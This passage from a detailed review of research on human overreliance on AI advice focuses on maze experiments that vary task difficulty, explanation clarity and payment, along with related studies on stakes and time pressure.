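Vasconcelos and colleagues use the account to reinterpret experiments in which explanations had failed. They think researchers had mostly studied cases where checking the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task. They suggest that the reviews in Bansal and colleagues' study were so easy to judge that an explanation could save little effort, while the arguments for the law-school questions were too complicated. They say much the same of a study by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) in which people estimated the calories in photographed meals. The AI's explanation broke each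 meal into ingredients, and adding up their calories is about as much work as guessing the total. In an experiment on answering open-ended questions, some explanations did help people detect errors, and Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that this task was hard enough for an explanation to save work.

They proposed all of this after seeing the results, and they present it as conjecture. It rests on their own judgment of how much effort each task and explanation required. The reasoning could also fit almost any failure, since an explanation that doesn't help can be put down to the task being too easy if the task was quick, or to the explanation being too hard if the task was slow. To test the account, researchers have to set both kinds of difficulty themselves and state their predictions before collecting data, as Vasconcelos and colleagues did in most of their maze studies.

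Even if the rereading is right, it explains only why explanations made no difference. People who find an explanation too much effort to check should ignore it and accept as many wrong answers as they would have without it. Yet Bansal and colleagues' participants, and the people who saw the apartment-price formula, sometimes seemed to handle errors worse than people without an explanation. The effort of checking can't by itself explain why people would accept more wrong answers. The explanation may have made the AI seem more accurate and checking therefore less useful, which would fit the framework.

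### Trust, habit and failed checks

The participant in the illustration knows how accurate the AI is, but real users have to guess. She would reach 95% accuracy after checking if she caught and corrected three-quarters of the AI's errors and never rejected a right answer. If she wrongly believes the AI is right 90% of the time, she expects the same check to earn her 0.75 cents more instead of 1.5. She would then spend at most 2.25 seconds on it, so she would skip the 4-second check even though it would have been worth her time.

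People may not correct such a mistake, because those who don't check seldom find out that the AI was wrong. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026) simulates users who repeatedly choose whether to solve a task themselves, accept an AI's answer or verify it. They learn how good an answer is only by verifying it, and unchecked answers tend to look better than they are. In one version, users also see how often others accept answers unchecked, which makes accepting more attractive. The model's measure of overreliance, which weights unchecked answers by how wrong they are, then rises from about 0.30 to 0.51. These results follow from rules that Biswas chose and don't measure how strong the effects are in real life, but they illustrate how people who weigh costs and benefits could end up hardly checking at all.

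Trust can also come from features that have little to do with accuracy, such as a system's name or manner. Vasconcelos and colleagues tried to keep trust from affecting their results by calling the AI's answers "suggestions", telling participants nothing about its accuracy and giving no feedback during the test. In pilot studies, small changes such as adding a progress bar or naming the AI had affected the results. The maze studies can therefore show that effort matters when trust stays roughly constant, but not how the effects of effort and trust compare in an ordinary product whose makers want people to trust it.

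Habit is harder to separate from an unconscious choice, since in both cases the person accepts without reflection. Only someone who weighs costs should respond to a clearer explanation. There may also be a mixture of the two, in which people weigh the costs over the first few tasks, settle on a routine and then stop reconsidering it. An explanation that became clear halfway through would come too late for them. (This may be one reason to let people practise with an explanation before measuring how they use it, which the maze studies did.)

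The account is least informative about checks that fail. Suppose an explanation takes 4 seconds to read but helps the participant catch only a tenth of the AI's errors. Checking raises her accuracy from 80% to 82%, a gain of 0.2 cents, which is equivalent to 0.6 seconds of her time. She would do better to skip the check, but she may not know that. She reads the explanation, finds nothing wrong with it and accepts the answer, believing that she has checked it.

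People do seem to rely on weak checks of this kind. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites a study in which several people considered a chatbot more reliable than web search because its answers "sounded reasonable". That test takes almost no effort, and a fluent wrong answer will usually pass it. *VArify* (2026), which presents a tool for checking AI answers about food science, cites a finding that even specialists in the kind of database the tool relies on could trust wrong answers too much when they came with helpful-looking diagrams.

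Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that many common explanations, unlike theirs, don't let a person check the AI's answer. A path drawn through a maze shows every step, so if the answer is wrong, the error is visible somewhere along the path. Highlighted words in a review indicate what influenced the AI, but they don't establish whether the review is positive, even if they are quick to read.

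## The maze experiments on task difficulty and explanation clarity

Vasconcelos and colleagues used mazes to test the cost-benefit account because solving a maze requires no special knowledge. They could also make the mazes harder in steps and the explanations easier or harder to follow.

The researchers turned to mazes after two earlier studies in which people answered questions about Wikipedia text with an AI's help. The text was one paragraph long in the easy version and five in the hard one, and the explanation highlighted the AI's answer in the text. The expected effects did not appear, so the researchers stopped both studies early, with far fewer participants than planned, and published no results. They suspected that five paragraphs were hardly more work than one because people could skim for key words. Of those who had the hard version without explanations, at least 7 of 17 in one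 study and 17 of 57 in the other described doing something like this.

The researchers also revised their theory after these studies. They first expected an explanation to add work on an easy task, but later decided that it just doesn't save any. They registered most of their maze predictions in advance, but they chose mazes as a task where they expected the effect to appear. The maze results can therefore show that explanations sometimes reduce overreliance, but not how often.

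### The task and the simulated AI

Every maze had four possible exits. Easy mazes measured 10×10 squares, medium mazes 25×25 and hard mazes 50×50. Six workers from Prolific tried the mazes without AI help. The researchers dropped any easy maze that one of the six got wrong, and any medium or hard maze that all six got right. As a result, people were more likely to make mistakes on the larger mazes, which also took longer to solve.

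The researchers fixed the simulated AI's answers in advance so that 80% were right. They spread its errors evenly over mazes with short, medium and long solutions, so that participants could not learn to expect errors on one kind of maze. Some participants also saw a highlight explanation, a red line from the starting point to the exit the AI had chosen. The line followed the true route when the AI was right and went through a wall when it was wrong.

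Tracing the line was much quicker than solving a large maze, because there were no dead ends to explore. Fok and Weld compare this to NP-complete problems in computer science, for which finding a solution can take an exhaustive search but checking one is fast. They call the maze unusual among the tasks in this field, since most explanations don't let a person check the answer.

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that their task resembles a game such as chess, where an AI might recommend a move and show how play could continue. The resemblance is limited because a chess opponent may reply differently, so the displayed continuation can't show whether a move is good the way an unbroken path through the maze shows which exit is right.

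Participants first solved some mazes alone and then practised with the AI, and learned after each maze whether they had been right. The researchers added this training because people in pilot tests had behaved erratically until they got used to the AI. In the test that followed, participants got no feedback. Because hard mazes take so long, the researchers halved the number of mazes for people who worked on those:

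| | Easy and medium mazes | Hard mazes |
|---|---|---|
| Solved alone | 4 | 2 |
| Practice with the AI | 10, with 2 wrong AI answers | 5, with 1 wrong AI answer |
| Test with the AI | 30, with 6 wrong AI answers | 15, with 3 wrong AI answers |

Participants in the three studies described here received the flat $4 payment.

### Study 1: larger mazes

Study 1 had 340 participants. Half saw only the AI's answer, and half also saw the highlighted path. In each half, 85 people worked on easy and medium mazes and another 85 on hard ones.

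The researchers expected people without an explanation to overrely more on medium mazes than on easy ones. They expected the highlighted path to make no difference on easy mazes and to reduce overreliance on medium and hard ones. The results matched these predictions except on the medium mazes, where the reduction was too uncertain to count. (A further prediction, about need for cognition, also failed.)

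| Comparison | Difference in log-odds | 95% credible interval | Approximate overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only: increase from easy to medium mazes | 3.97 | 2.53 to 5.48 | 0.3% → 20% |
| Reduction with highlighted path, easy mazes | 0.16 | −1.68 to 2.17 | 0.3% → 0.3% |
| Reduction with highlighted path, medium mazes | 0.92 | −0.31 to 2.08 | 20% → 9% |
| Reduction with highlighted path, hard mazes | 1.74 | 0.89 to 2.76 | 67% → 27% |

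A 95% credible interval is the range that contains the true value with 95% probability, given the data and the statistical model. The researchers counted a difference as notable when its interval excluded zero. Of the three effects of the highlighted path, only the one on hard mazes met this criterion.

The differences are not percentage points. In the 2023 paper, the researchers write out the model's formula without naming its scale. But in the appendix to their 2022 version, Vasconcelos and colleagues describe a logistic model with the same structure and nearly the same estimates. Such a model works in log-odds. If *p* is the share of wrong AI answers that people accept, then

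log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

At 50% overreliance, the odds of accepting a wrong answer are 1 to 1, and the log-odds are 0. Reducing the log-odds by 1.74 divides the odds by about 5.7, which lowers overreliance to about 15%. The ends of the interval would correspond to 29% and 6%. The same reduction makes less difference when overreliance is already low. Starting from 5%, it would lower overreliance to about 1%, a fall of 4 points instead of 35.

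The percentages in the table come from converting the coefficients in the 2022 appendix. The researchers label the mazes "hard" there, but the values match the results for the medium mazes. The percentages describe a typical person on a typical maze, and averages over all participants would be somewhat closer to 50%. They are also rough. Another model in the same appendix, apparently also of the medium mazes, implies 3% overreliance with the highlighted path instead of 9%.

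Even so, showing the path had a large effect on hard mazes. People who saw only the AI's answer accepted about two-thirds of its errors. People who saw the path still accepted about a quarter, even though it went through a wall each time the AI was wrong.

On hard mazes, the highlighted path also made people more accurate overall, although the researchers had not planned this analysis. General suspicion of the AI cannot explain the whole gain, because someone who rejected its answers indiscriminately would have lost more on the 12 mazes where it was right than she gained on the 3 where it was wrong. But catching more errors could not raise accuracy by much. If overreliance fell by 40 percentage points, a participant would reject 1.2 more wrong answers on average, which would add at most 8 percentage points to her accuracy over 15 mazes.

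In a summary caption, Vasconcelos and colleagues write that explanations also reduced overreliance on easier tasks. This is evidently a mistake, since their estimates for easy and medium mazes don't support it.

### Evidence that the effect grows with difficulty

The explanation's estimated effect rises with maze size, from 0.16 to 0.92 to 1.74, as the cost-benefit account predicts. But an effect that is clear on hard mazes and unclear on easy ones may still be the same size on both, so researchers have to test the interaction, meaning whether the explanation's effect changes with difficulty.

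Vasconcelos and colleagues did not report such a test. They analysed the hard mazes in a separate model, which couldn't compare them with the others. Their model of the easy and medium mazes included an interaction, and their 2022 appendix gives its estimate as −0.93, with no interval or significance test.

In log-odds, the explanation's effect on hard mazes was 1.58 larger than its effect on easy mazes and 0.82 larger than its effect on medium mazes. A rough calculation from the published intervals gives intervals of about −0.6 to 3.7 for the first difference and −0.7 to 2.3 for the second. Both include zero, so the results are compatible with an explanation that works equally well, in log-odds, on mazes of every size.

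The pattern looks much stronger in percentage points, where the reductions are about 0, 10 and 40, but there was almost nothing to reduce on the easy mazes. If people accept 0.3% of the AI's errors without an explanation, even a perfect explanation can lower that by only 0.3 points. Any appreciable benefit on hard mazes would then have been larger than the benefit on easy ones, whatever caused it. The cost-benefit account predicts that people will catch errors on easy mazes without help, but so does the much simpler idea that people reject answers they can see are wrong.

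The prediction of no difference on easy mazes was also difficult to disprove. Vasconcelos and colleagues had switched to Bayesian statistics to test such predictions, but they counted this one as confirmed only because the interval included zero. That interval ranged from a fivefold increase in the odds of accepting a wrong answer to a ninefold decrease. On the medium mazes, they counted a prediction as failed because the interval included zero.

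They describe the easy-maze result as a replication of earlier experiments in which explanations had not helped. The comparison is doubtful because all six testers had solved every easy maze, which left almost no mistakes for an explanation to prevent. In Bansal and colleagues' study, people working alone misjudged 13% of the beer reviews, so an explanation could have prevented mistakes, but it still didn't help.

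Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that the medium mazes were not hard enough for the explanation to save much work. That may be right, or the study may have been too small to show an effect. A fall from 20% to 9% would be useful, and the interval includes anything between a fall to 3% and a rise to 25%.

### Few errors per person and no unaided answers

Each person in the hard group saw only three wrong AI answers, so an individual's overreliance had to be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. (Vasconcelos and colleagues mention four wrong answers in the 2022 version, but halving the six errors in the longer test gives three.) The 85 people in each condition still made 255 decisions in total, enough to detect a large difference.

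The result may depend on a few mazes, though. The researchers don't report how many different hard mazes the AI got wrong. In their model, they let overreliance vary from maze to maze, but assumed the explanation helped equally on all of them. If the break in the wall was easy to spot in one maze and well hidden in another, the published interval is probably too narrow.

When people saw only the AI's answer, overreliance increased from easy to medium mazes. This is the clearest result about difficulty itself, because the same people did both sizes. It is less certain how much of the increase was due to the AI. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, criticise the maze studies and similar work for not comparing people's decisions with the decisions they would have made unaided. On larger mazes, more of the mistakes people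 would make unaided will match the AI's.

If people working alone got 20% of the medium mazes wrong, with their mistakes spread evenly across the wrong exits, about 7 of the 20 percentage points of overreliance would be coincidence. Coincidence can't account for most of the overreliance on the hard mazes. Even someone who got every hard maze wrong would match the AI's error only a third of the time, far below the 67% overreliance rate, unless the AI's wrong exits were unusually tempting.

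Overreliance also seemed to rise with difficulty in *Guided By AI* (2024), an experiment in which people explored data with AI suggestions. Of the suggestions people accepted, 2.97% were irrelevant on a hard task and 1.45% on an easy one. But the AI was less accurate on the hard task, so people had more irrelevant suggestions to accept.

Even when the AI clearly influenced people, overreliance alone doesn't show why they accepted its answer. One person may accept it at once to avoid the work, while another may search a 50×50 maze for several minutes, get lost and then give up. The cost-benefit account is mainly about the first person, but an explanation could help both. After the test, Vasconcelos and colleagues asked participants whether they had ignored the AI, solved the maze first and then compared answers, started from the AI's suggestion and checked it, or always accepted it. Their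 responses might have helped to separate these cases, but the paper doesn't report them. It also doesn't report how long people spent on each maze, which would have shown whether the path saved them time.

### Study 2: directions in words

In Study 2, the researchers recruited 170 new people and changed the explanation to written directions beside the maze, which gave the AI's route with one word for each step. They compared this group with the 170 people who had seen the highlighted path in Study 1.

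Overreliance was lower with the highlighted path than with written directions. The difference was −1.63 on both medium mazes (interval −2.78 to −0.56) and hard mazes (interval −2.57 to −0.69). On the hard mazes, this implies an overreliance of about 65% for people with written directions, almost the same as the 67% for people who saw only the AI's answer. An unplanned analysis found no difference between written directions and no explanation at any maze size.

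This result is some of the best evidence for the cost-benefit account, because the two explanations contained the same information. Both gave the complete route, and anyone who followed either one to the end would have found every error. If any explanation were enough to make people more careful, the written directions should have helped too. Stanford HAI says they didn't help because checking them was as complex as solving the maze.

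Vasconcelos and colleagues also see the result as evidence against the idea that people take an explanation as a sign of competence. If they did, written directions should have produced more overreliance than no explanation. There was no sign of this on hard mazes, but the medium mazes provide weaker evidence against the idea. On those, the highlighted path reduced overreliance by 0.92 compared with no explanation and by 1.63 compared with written directions. These estimates suggest that written directions raised overreliance from about 20% to about 33%, though the researchers give no interval for that comparison and the increase could well be due to chance. The highlighted path's clear advantage on medium mazes was therefore over a laborious explanation, and its advantage over no explanation remains unproven.

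Half of Study 2's 340 participants came from Study 1, so the two studies are not independent. If the people who saw the highlighted path happened to be unusually attentive, both studies would exaggerate its benefit. The researchers put all the newly recruited people in the written group, so they did not assign explanations at random. Everyone came from Prolific under the same admission rules, so a large difference between the groups is unlikely but possible. The strongest support for the highlighted path's benefit comes from a later experiment on bonuses, in which 114 new participants worked on hard mazes and those with the highlighted path again overrelied less.

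### Study 3: paths that mark the error

Many people still accepted wrong answers when they saw the highlighted path. In Study 3, Vasconcelos and colleagues asked whether some overreliance would remain however obvious the error was. They recruited 31 more people for hard mazes and gave them one of two new explanations. For 16 people, the line stopped where it hit a wall. For the other 15, it continued beyond the wall but changed from red to blue. They compared these people with the 255 who had worked on hard mazes in Studies 1 and 2, for a total of 286. The study was exploratory and had no registered predictions.

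No one who saw the blue line accepted a wrong answer. The line that stopped at the wall also led to much less overreliance than the AI's answer alone, with a difference of 3.34 (interval 1.31 to 5.36), which corresponds to a fall from 67% to about 7%. Compared with the ordinary highlighted path, the difference was 1.48 (interval −0.49 to 3.60), so it is unclear whether stopping the line helped.

On the log-odds scale, the blue line's estimated advantage over the AI's answer alone was 41.7, with an interval from 5.1 to 153.8. These numbers are so large because log-odds fall without limit as overreliance approaches 0%. The estimate therefore shows that the reduction was large, but not how large.

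The figure of 0% comes from only 15 people, who made about 45 decisions between them. If 18% of the people on Prolific would sometimes accept a wrong answer despite the blue line, a group of 15 would still include none of them about 5% of the time. The true rate is probably low, but the sample is too small to show that it is zero.

Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude from this result that people are unlikely to agree with an AI if they know it is wrong. Few would dispute that, but it has little to do with how well people understand explanations. Once participants had learned in training that a blue line meant a wrong answer, they no longer needed to trace the path or understand it.

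To colour the line, a program has to compare the AI's route with the walls and find the illegal step. A system with such a program could discard the faulty route and search again instead of showing it to a person. Error alarms are possible where software can check an AI's work separately, as with arithmetic. They are much harder to build for a task such as deciding whether a hotel review is genuine, where no simple rule separates right answers from wrong ones.

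Stanford HAI ranks the four kinds of explanation from complex to simple, starting with written directions and ending with the blue line. The ranking makes sense as a measure of how much effort participants needed to check the route. But the highlighted path made it easier for participants to check the route themselves, while with the blue line the checking was already done and they had almost nothing left to check. Only the comparison between written directions and the highlighted path therefore tests explanation clarity by itself.

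All the maze explanations were also more reliable than most real ones. Fok and Weld point out that an illegal path through a maze doesn't prove that no legal path exists. In these experiments a path through a wall always meant a wrong exit, because the researchers drew the true route whenever the AI was right. A real AI can reach a right answer through faulty reasoning, so people who reject every answer with a visibly flawed explanation would reject some right ones. The maze studies could not detect this kind of underreliance. Vasconcelos and colleagues expect poorer explanations to increase overreliance in the same way as harder ones, but they didn't test this.

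## The maze experiments on payment and the value of an explanation

In their first three studies, Vasconcelos and colleagues varied how much work it took to check the AI's answer. In the last two, they tested the cost-benefit account's predictions by varying how much a right answer paid, and then asking how much pay people would give up for an explanation.

### Study 4: one cent or fifty cents

The 114 participants in Study 4 all worked on hard mazes. Half saw only the AI's answer, and half also saw the highlighted path. Everyone did one block of mazes at $0.01 per right answer and another at $0.50, in random order. To make the blocks equal, the researchers added a maze with a wrong AI answer to the usual 15, so the AI was wrong on four of the 16 mazes. Participants could earn up to 8 cents in the $0.01 block and up to $4 in the $0.50 block, as much as the flat payment for a whole maze study.

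Participants overrelied less when a right answer paid fifty times as much. The log-odds of accepting a wrong answer fell by 0.93 (interval 0.41 to 1.46), which would take overreliance from 50% to 28% (interval 19% to 40%). The highlighted path again reduced overreliance, by 2.47 in log-odds (interval 1.72 to 3.36), which would take it from 50% to about 8%. So the clear explanation had a larger estimated effect than the increase in pay. The researchers had registered both predictions in advance.

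The design probably made the bonus look more powerful than it would have if each person had been offered only one amount. The researchers gave everyone both bonuses on purpose, because people judge a sum of money against other sums they have in mind. But someone who has just earned 50 cents a maze may stop trying when the rate drops to one cent. Every block had a bonus, so the study can't show whether 50 cents made people more careful or one cent made them less careful.

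The interval for the bonus may also be too narrow. Each participant saw only about two wrong answers at each bonus rate, and the statistical model assumed that the bonus affected everyone equally. Vasconcelos and colleagues justify this assumption by saying that the factors they studied did not vary within a person, but the bonus did.

### The bonuses and the break-even rule

In the earlier illustration of the break-even rule, the participant valued her time at $12 an hour and the AI was right 80% of the time. For her, a bonus of one cent makes a check worth at most 0.45 seconds, and a bonus of 50 cents makes it worth up to 22.5 seconds. (With the AI's actual accuracy in this test, 75%, the limits would be 0.6 and 30 seconds, but participants had practised with an AI that was right 80% of the time.)

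Under the rule, a one-cent bonus justifies only half a second of checking, which is too little to check a 50×50 maze even with the path highlighted. At 50 cents, a participant has time to trace the red path but perhaps not to solve the whole maze. The rule therefore predicts that the larger bonus will help most when people can see the path.

Study 4 could have tested this prediction, which is more specific than the claim that higher pay reduces overreliance. However, Vasconcelos and colleagues analysed the bonus and the explanation in two separate models and did not report whether the bonus reduced overreliance more in one group than in the other. The simpler theory that people try harder for more money fits the published result equally well.

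### Study 5: giving up pay for an explanation

For Study 5, Vasconcelos and colleagues adapted cognitive effort discounting, a method that Westbrook, Kester and Braver introduced in 2013. It measures how much pay people will give up to do an easier version of a task. A participant chooses between a demanding task for a fixed sum and an easier one for less. The experimenter then lowers the pay for the easier task if she chose it and raises that pay if she didn't. After several choices, the offer should settle near the point where she doesn't mind which task she does. The gap between the two payments at that point is how much pay she will give up to do the easier task.

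In the maze version, the demanding option was a maze with only the AI's answer, for 100 credits. The easier option was a maze with the answer and an explanation, for 50 credits at first. (In places the paper describes the demanding option as doing the maze alone, but its illustration of the choice shows the AI's answer in both options.) Participants first practised with the explanation and then made five choices. The paper prints this rule for changing the offer:

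- if she chooses the answer alone, next offer = (current offer + 100) / 2
- if she chooses the explanation, next offer = (current offer + previous offer) / 2

The "previous offer" before the first choice counts as zero. The value of the explanation is 100 minus the offer after the fifth choice. The table shows one participant who never takes the explanation and one who always does. The last row shows what the second participant would see in a true binary search, which halves the remaining range after every choice.

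| | Choice 1 | Choice 2 | Choice 3 | Choice 4 | Choice 5 | Final offer | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never takes it | 50 | 75 | 87.5 | 93.8 | 96.9 | 98.4 | 1.6 |
| Always takes it, printed rule | 50 | 25 | 37.5 | 31.3 | 34.4 | 32.8 | 67.2 |
| Always takes it, binary search | 50 | 25 | 12.5 | 6.3 | 3.1 | 1.6 | 98.4 |

The printed rule works for the first participant but not for the second. After the second participant accepts 25 credits, the offer rises to 37.5, although she has just shown she would take less. The rule also fails for someone who accepts 50 and then refuses 25, because the next offer is 62.5, more than she has already accepted.

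It is unclear whether the researchers ran the study this way. The text says that the procedure is equivalent to a binary search and that the offer falls whenever a participant takes the easier option. The formula contradicts both statements, so it may be only a mistake in the write-up. The paper's appendix lists the questionnaires and statistical models but not the procedure. If the researchers did use the printed rule, no explanation could score above 67.2 credits, and the study would have understated how much some people valued it. This would probably have shrunk the differences between conditions rather than created them.

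### What the credits measured

Study 5 had 76 participants, split evenly between two comparisons. In the first, people gave up 16.96 more credits for the highlighted path on medium mazes than on easy ones (interval 5.22 to 28.7). In the second, which used only medium mazes, people gave up 18.61 more credits for the highlighted path than for written directions (interval 9.51 to 27.79). Both results match the predictions. The researchers did not test hard mazes but presumed the differences would be larger there.

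On medium mazes, 100 credits were worth 10 cents, so the highlighted path was worth about 1.9 cents more than written directions. At $12 an hour, a person earns that much in 5.6 seconds, which is a plausible amount of time to save by following a line instead of written directions.

On easy mazes, 100 credits were worth 5 cents, compared with 10 cents on medium mazes. This difference makes the comparison between the two more convincing. A participant who valued the path at one cent on either maze would give up 20 credits for it on an easy maze and 10 on a medium one, but participants gave up more credits on medium mazes. In money, they valued the path at least 1.7 cents more on medium mazes than on easy ones.

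People may have been paying for greater accuracy as well as to avoid effort, because they earned credits only for right answers. Suppose the path raised a participant's chance of being right from 80% to 95%. An 80% chance of 100 credits is worth about the same as a 95% chance of 84, so she should be willing to give up 16 credits even if both options took equal effort. That is close to the differences in the study. This is consistent with the cost-benefit account, in which greater accuracy is a benefit, but it means the credits don't measure saved effort alone.

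Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people make a strategic decision when they overrely. Study 5 supports part of this. Someone who meant to accept every answer without checking it would have no use for an explanation and would take the 100 credits, so people who paid for the path presumably intended to look at it. But the researchers don't report whether the people who gave up the most pay also caught the most errors. The link between how much people value an explanation and how much they overrely comes from comparing different people in different studies. It is weak for medium mazes, where the path did not clearly reduce overreliance compared with the answer alone.

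### Bonuses and professional stakes

Vasconcelos and colleagues treat the bonus as a stand-in for other benefits of being right, including professional ones. They suggest that people may rely less on AI for important decisions. In an interview with Stanford HAI, Vasconcelos said that bonuses for correct decisions might not work outside the laboratory, but that making a task more interesting or satisfying could have the same effect.

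A bonus differs from professional stakes partly because it is a gain, while a doctor or judge who gets a decision wrong mostly faces losses, the worst of which fall on someone else. Vasconcelos and colleagues raise this problem by citing prospect theory, which holds that people weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. (Their paper states it the other way round, evidently by mistake.) They expect the prospect of a loss to change how people weigh the downsides of a decision, perhaps regardless of how hard the task is or how clear the explanation is, but they did not test this.

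Professionals may also have less time. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Jacobs and colleagues in which clinicians had no time for feature-based explanations of predictions about individual patients and asked for evidence that the tool had been validated in clinical use. Under the break-even rule, clinical work raises both the benefit of a right answer and the cost of checking. Suppose a doctor would pay $100 to avoid an error, and checking would raise her accuracy from 95% to 97%. The check is worth $2, or one minute of her time at $120 an hour. If her schedule allows only ten seconds, she can't make a one-minute check, however much she values avoiding the error.

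*When Thinking Pays Off* names medical diagnosis, legal review and content moderation as areas where this is likely to be a problem. Large caseloads make independent judgment hard, and pay may not reflect the value of that judgment.

### Later experiments on stakes

Three recent experiments varied what people could gain or lose by their answers. None compared different explanations, so they are evidence about whether rewards reduce overreliance in general, but not about whether rewards make people study an explanation.

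The largest set comes from *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026). Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could decline to answer. The researchers picked details that an AI system was likely to get wrong, and its advice was almost always wrong. Some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, while others had no money at stake. Because participants could lose money, these incentives are closer to professional stakes than the maze bonuses were, although the sums were just as small.

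The version most like the maze studies had 853 participants and showed the advice automatically. Among those who saw it, having money at stake raised the share of right answers from 7% to 14%. Among those without AI, the share was 27% with or without money at stake. Since money didn't change unaided accuracy, it must have changed how people treated the advice. The gain was still only about a third of the accuracy that people lost by having the AI. In an earlier version with 843 people, participants had to ask for the advice, and money reduced their requests from 5.27 to 4.53 out of six. Because nearly all the advice was bad, these experiments can't show whether money would also have led people to reject good advice.

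The bonuses for independent work in *When Thinking Pays Off* did have this effect. Acceptance fell most on images where the AI was better than people:

| Share accepted without attempting the task | No extra bonus | Bonus on every image | Bonus only where the AI's confidence was low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images where the AI does better | 73.4% | 29.7% | 52.3% |
| Images where people do better | 22.1% | 15.4% | 13.1% |

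Overall accuracy differed little between the payment schemes. It was 64.3% with ordinary pay, 63.2% with a bonus on every image and 65.3% with the targeted bonus. The paper reports that these small differences are statistically significant, but with 60 people in each group, chance could ordinarily easily produce gaps of about a tenth of a standard deviation. The very small p-values seem to result from the way the analysis weights participants.

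In the third experiment, higher stakes made overreliance worse. Johnson (2025), in *Raising the Stakes*, asked 52 people from Prolific to diagnose a bone disease in imaginary creatures made of blocks. A creature had the disease if it showed at least two of the listed symptoms. Participants judged 40 images alone, then judged the same images again with an AI that was right on 28 of them. For one group, the disease was mild and the bonus £1.50. For the other, it was life-threatening and the bonus £4.50, which participants would start to lose if their accuracy fell below 90%. (Everyone received the full £4.50 in the end.)

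Johnson predicted that the high-stakes group would take longer, be more accurate and overrely less. They did take longer over each diagnosis when they had the AI's advice, but they were no more accurate and accepted more of its errors (a small to medium effect). The payment scheme should have discouraged this, because someone who copied every AI answer would have scored 70%, too low to keep any of the larger bonus but enough to keep part of the smaller one.

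Johnson also looked at cases in which a participant had been right alone and the AI was wrong. In the low-stakes group, people who took longer were more likely to keep their right answer. In the high-stakes group, the two coefficients almost exactly cancel out, which leaves no relation between time and keeping a right answer. The estimates therefore don't support Johnson's summary, which says that people deferred more to wrong advice the longer they thought.

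The experiment was small, and it changed the story about the disease together with the money, so either could have caused the effect. If the effect is real, the break-even rule suggests one way to reconcile it with the maze results. A larger bonus increases the value of any accuracy a person gains by checking. In a maze, more effort leads to a definite answer, so checking can improve accuracy. The creatures' symptoms were hard to judge, and Johnson suggests that participants could not confirm their own diagnoses and deferred to the AI under pressure, perhaps to share the responsibility. If checking doesn't make a person more accurate than the AI, a larger bonus gives them no reason to check and may even give them a reason to accept the advice.

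### Time pressure

Time pressure makes checking harder, so the cost-benefit account predicts more overreliance. The limited evidence from professional fields partly supports this. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) examined AI advice in pathology, the diagnosis of disease from tissue samples. It used weight of advice, the same measure as the apartment-price study. The average across 28 participants was 0.48 without time pressure and 0.54 with it, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.017). The measure covers both good and bad advice, so a higher weight doesn't by itself mean that people accepted more errors.

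Other results on time pressure are mixed. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of AI support in emergency medicine, cites earlier research in which people were more likely to give up their first decision for the AI's recommendation when they had more time. The effect of time may depend on when the advice arrives, because people can save time by keeping a decision they have already made or, if they have not made one, by copying the AI. The same paper cites an experiment in which people under time pressure answered faster, with similar accuracy, when the AI's recommendation came before their own first decision.

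In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) report three studies in which 1,372 people answered reasoning questions and could consult a chatbot that the researchers had secretly set to be right or wrong. In the first study, people with access to the chatbot were 25 percentage points more accurate than people without it when the chatbot was right, and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. The second study added time pressure, and the third paid people for each right answer and told them after each question how they had done. Wrong advice still lowered accuracy in both. Under time pressure, correct advice made up for some of the accuracy that people lost by hurrying, so copying the chatbot was sometimes the better policy.

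## Experiments in which the hard cases were ambiguous

The large mazes were hard because they took a long time to solve, and Vasconcelos and colleagues found that explanations clearly reduced overreliance only on the hardest mazes. In *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* (Zhang, Buchner and colleagues, 2024), some decisions were hard because more than one answer looked plausible, and explanations seemed to help on the easy decisions but not on the hard ones.

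### Measuring ambiguity by disagreement

Researchers can make a maze harder by making it bigger, but ambiguity is more difficult to control. Zhang and colleagues first asked participants to rate the difficulty of each decision. The ratings drifted, because someone who gave the first few decisions the lowest rating might then meet an even easier one. The question also distracted people from the decisions. The researchers therefore measured how much people disagreed when they decided without AI instead.

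They adapted this measure from *How Accurate Does It Feel?* (2023), in which Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues asked 54 people whether single sentences described a jacket or a laptop. Everyone could tell that a sentence about pockets and a hood described a jacket, but a sentence about buying a cheap new one could have described either. Papenmeier's team called a sentence easy if everyone chose the right product, difficult if about 70 to 80% did, and impossible if about 40 to 60% did.

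Another 135 people then saw ten sentences of each kind, each labelled "jacket" or "laptop", and said whether the label was correct. For each person, eight of the ten labels were wrong on one kind of sentence, and all the other labels were right. In the sets with eight wrong labels, people accepted 21% of the labels on easy sentences, 58% on difficult ones and 67% on impossible ones. These figures include the two right labels in each set. If people accepted those two as often as other participants did, they accepted roughly 1%, 50% and 64% of the wrong labels.

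The 50% on difficult sentences is well above the 20 to 30% of people who had chosen the wrong product without seeing a label, but the 64% on impossible sentences is only slightly above the unaided error rate. Some participants said they had accepted the label when in doubt. Participants also judged the labels more accurate when the errors fell on ambiguous sentences. The labels were 73% accurate in all three groups, but the average estimate was 66% when the errors were on easy sentences and 78% when they were on impossible ones. Papenmeier and colleagues did not test explanations.

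Zhang and colleagues used a task with five possible answers. Their difficulty score depends on *a*, the share of people without AI who chose the most popular answer:

difficulty = 1 − (a − 0.2) / 0.8

The score is 0 if everyone chooses the same answer, 0.5 if 60% do, and 1 if people spread evenly over the five answers. It doesn't depend on which answer is right, so a question counts as easy if almost everyone chooses the same wrong answer. A case that leaves everyone unsure can also get the same score as one that splits people into two confident groups.

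### The biographies

Participants read short biographies from the internet and decided whether each person was a teacher, professor, physician, surgeon or psychologist. The AI was a simple classifier that used the words in a biography but not their order. In its own test, it classified 89% of the biographies correctly. Half of the participants saw only the AI's answer. The others also saw a feature-based explanation, which highlighted the words that counted most for and against that answer.

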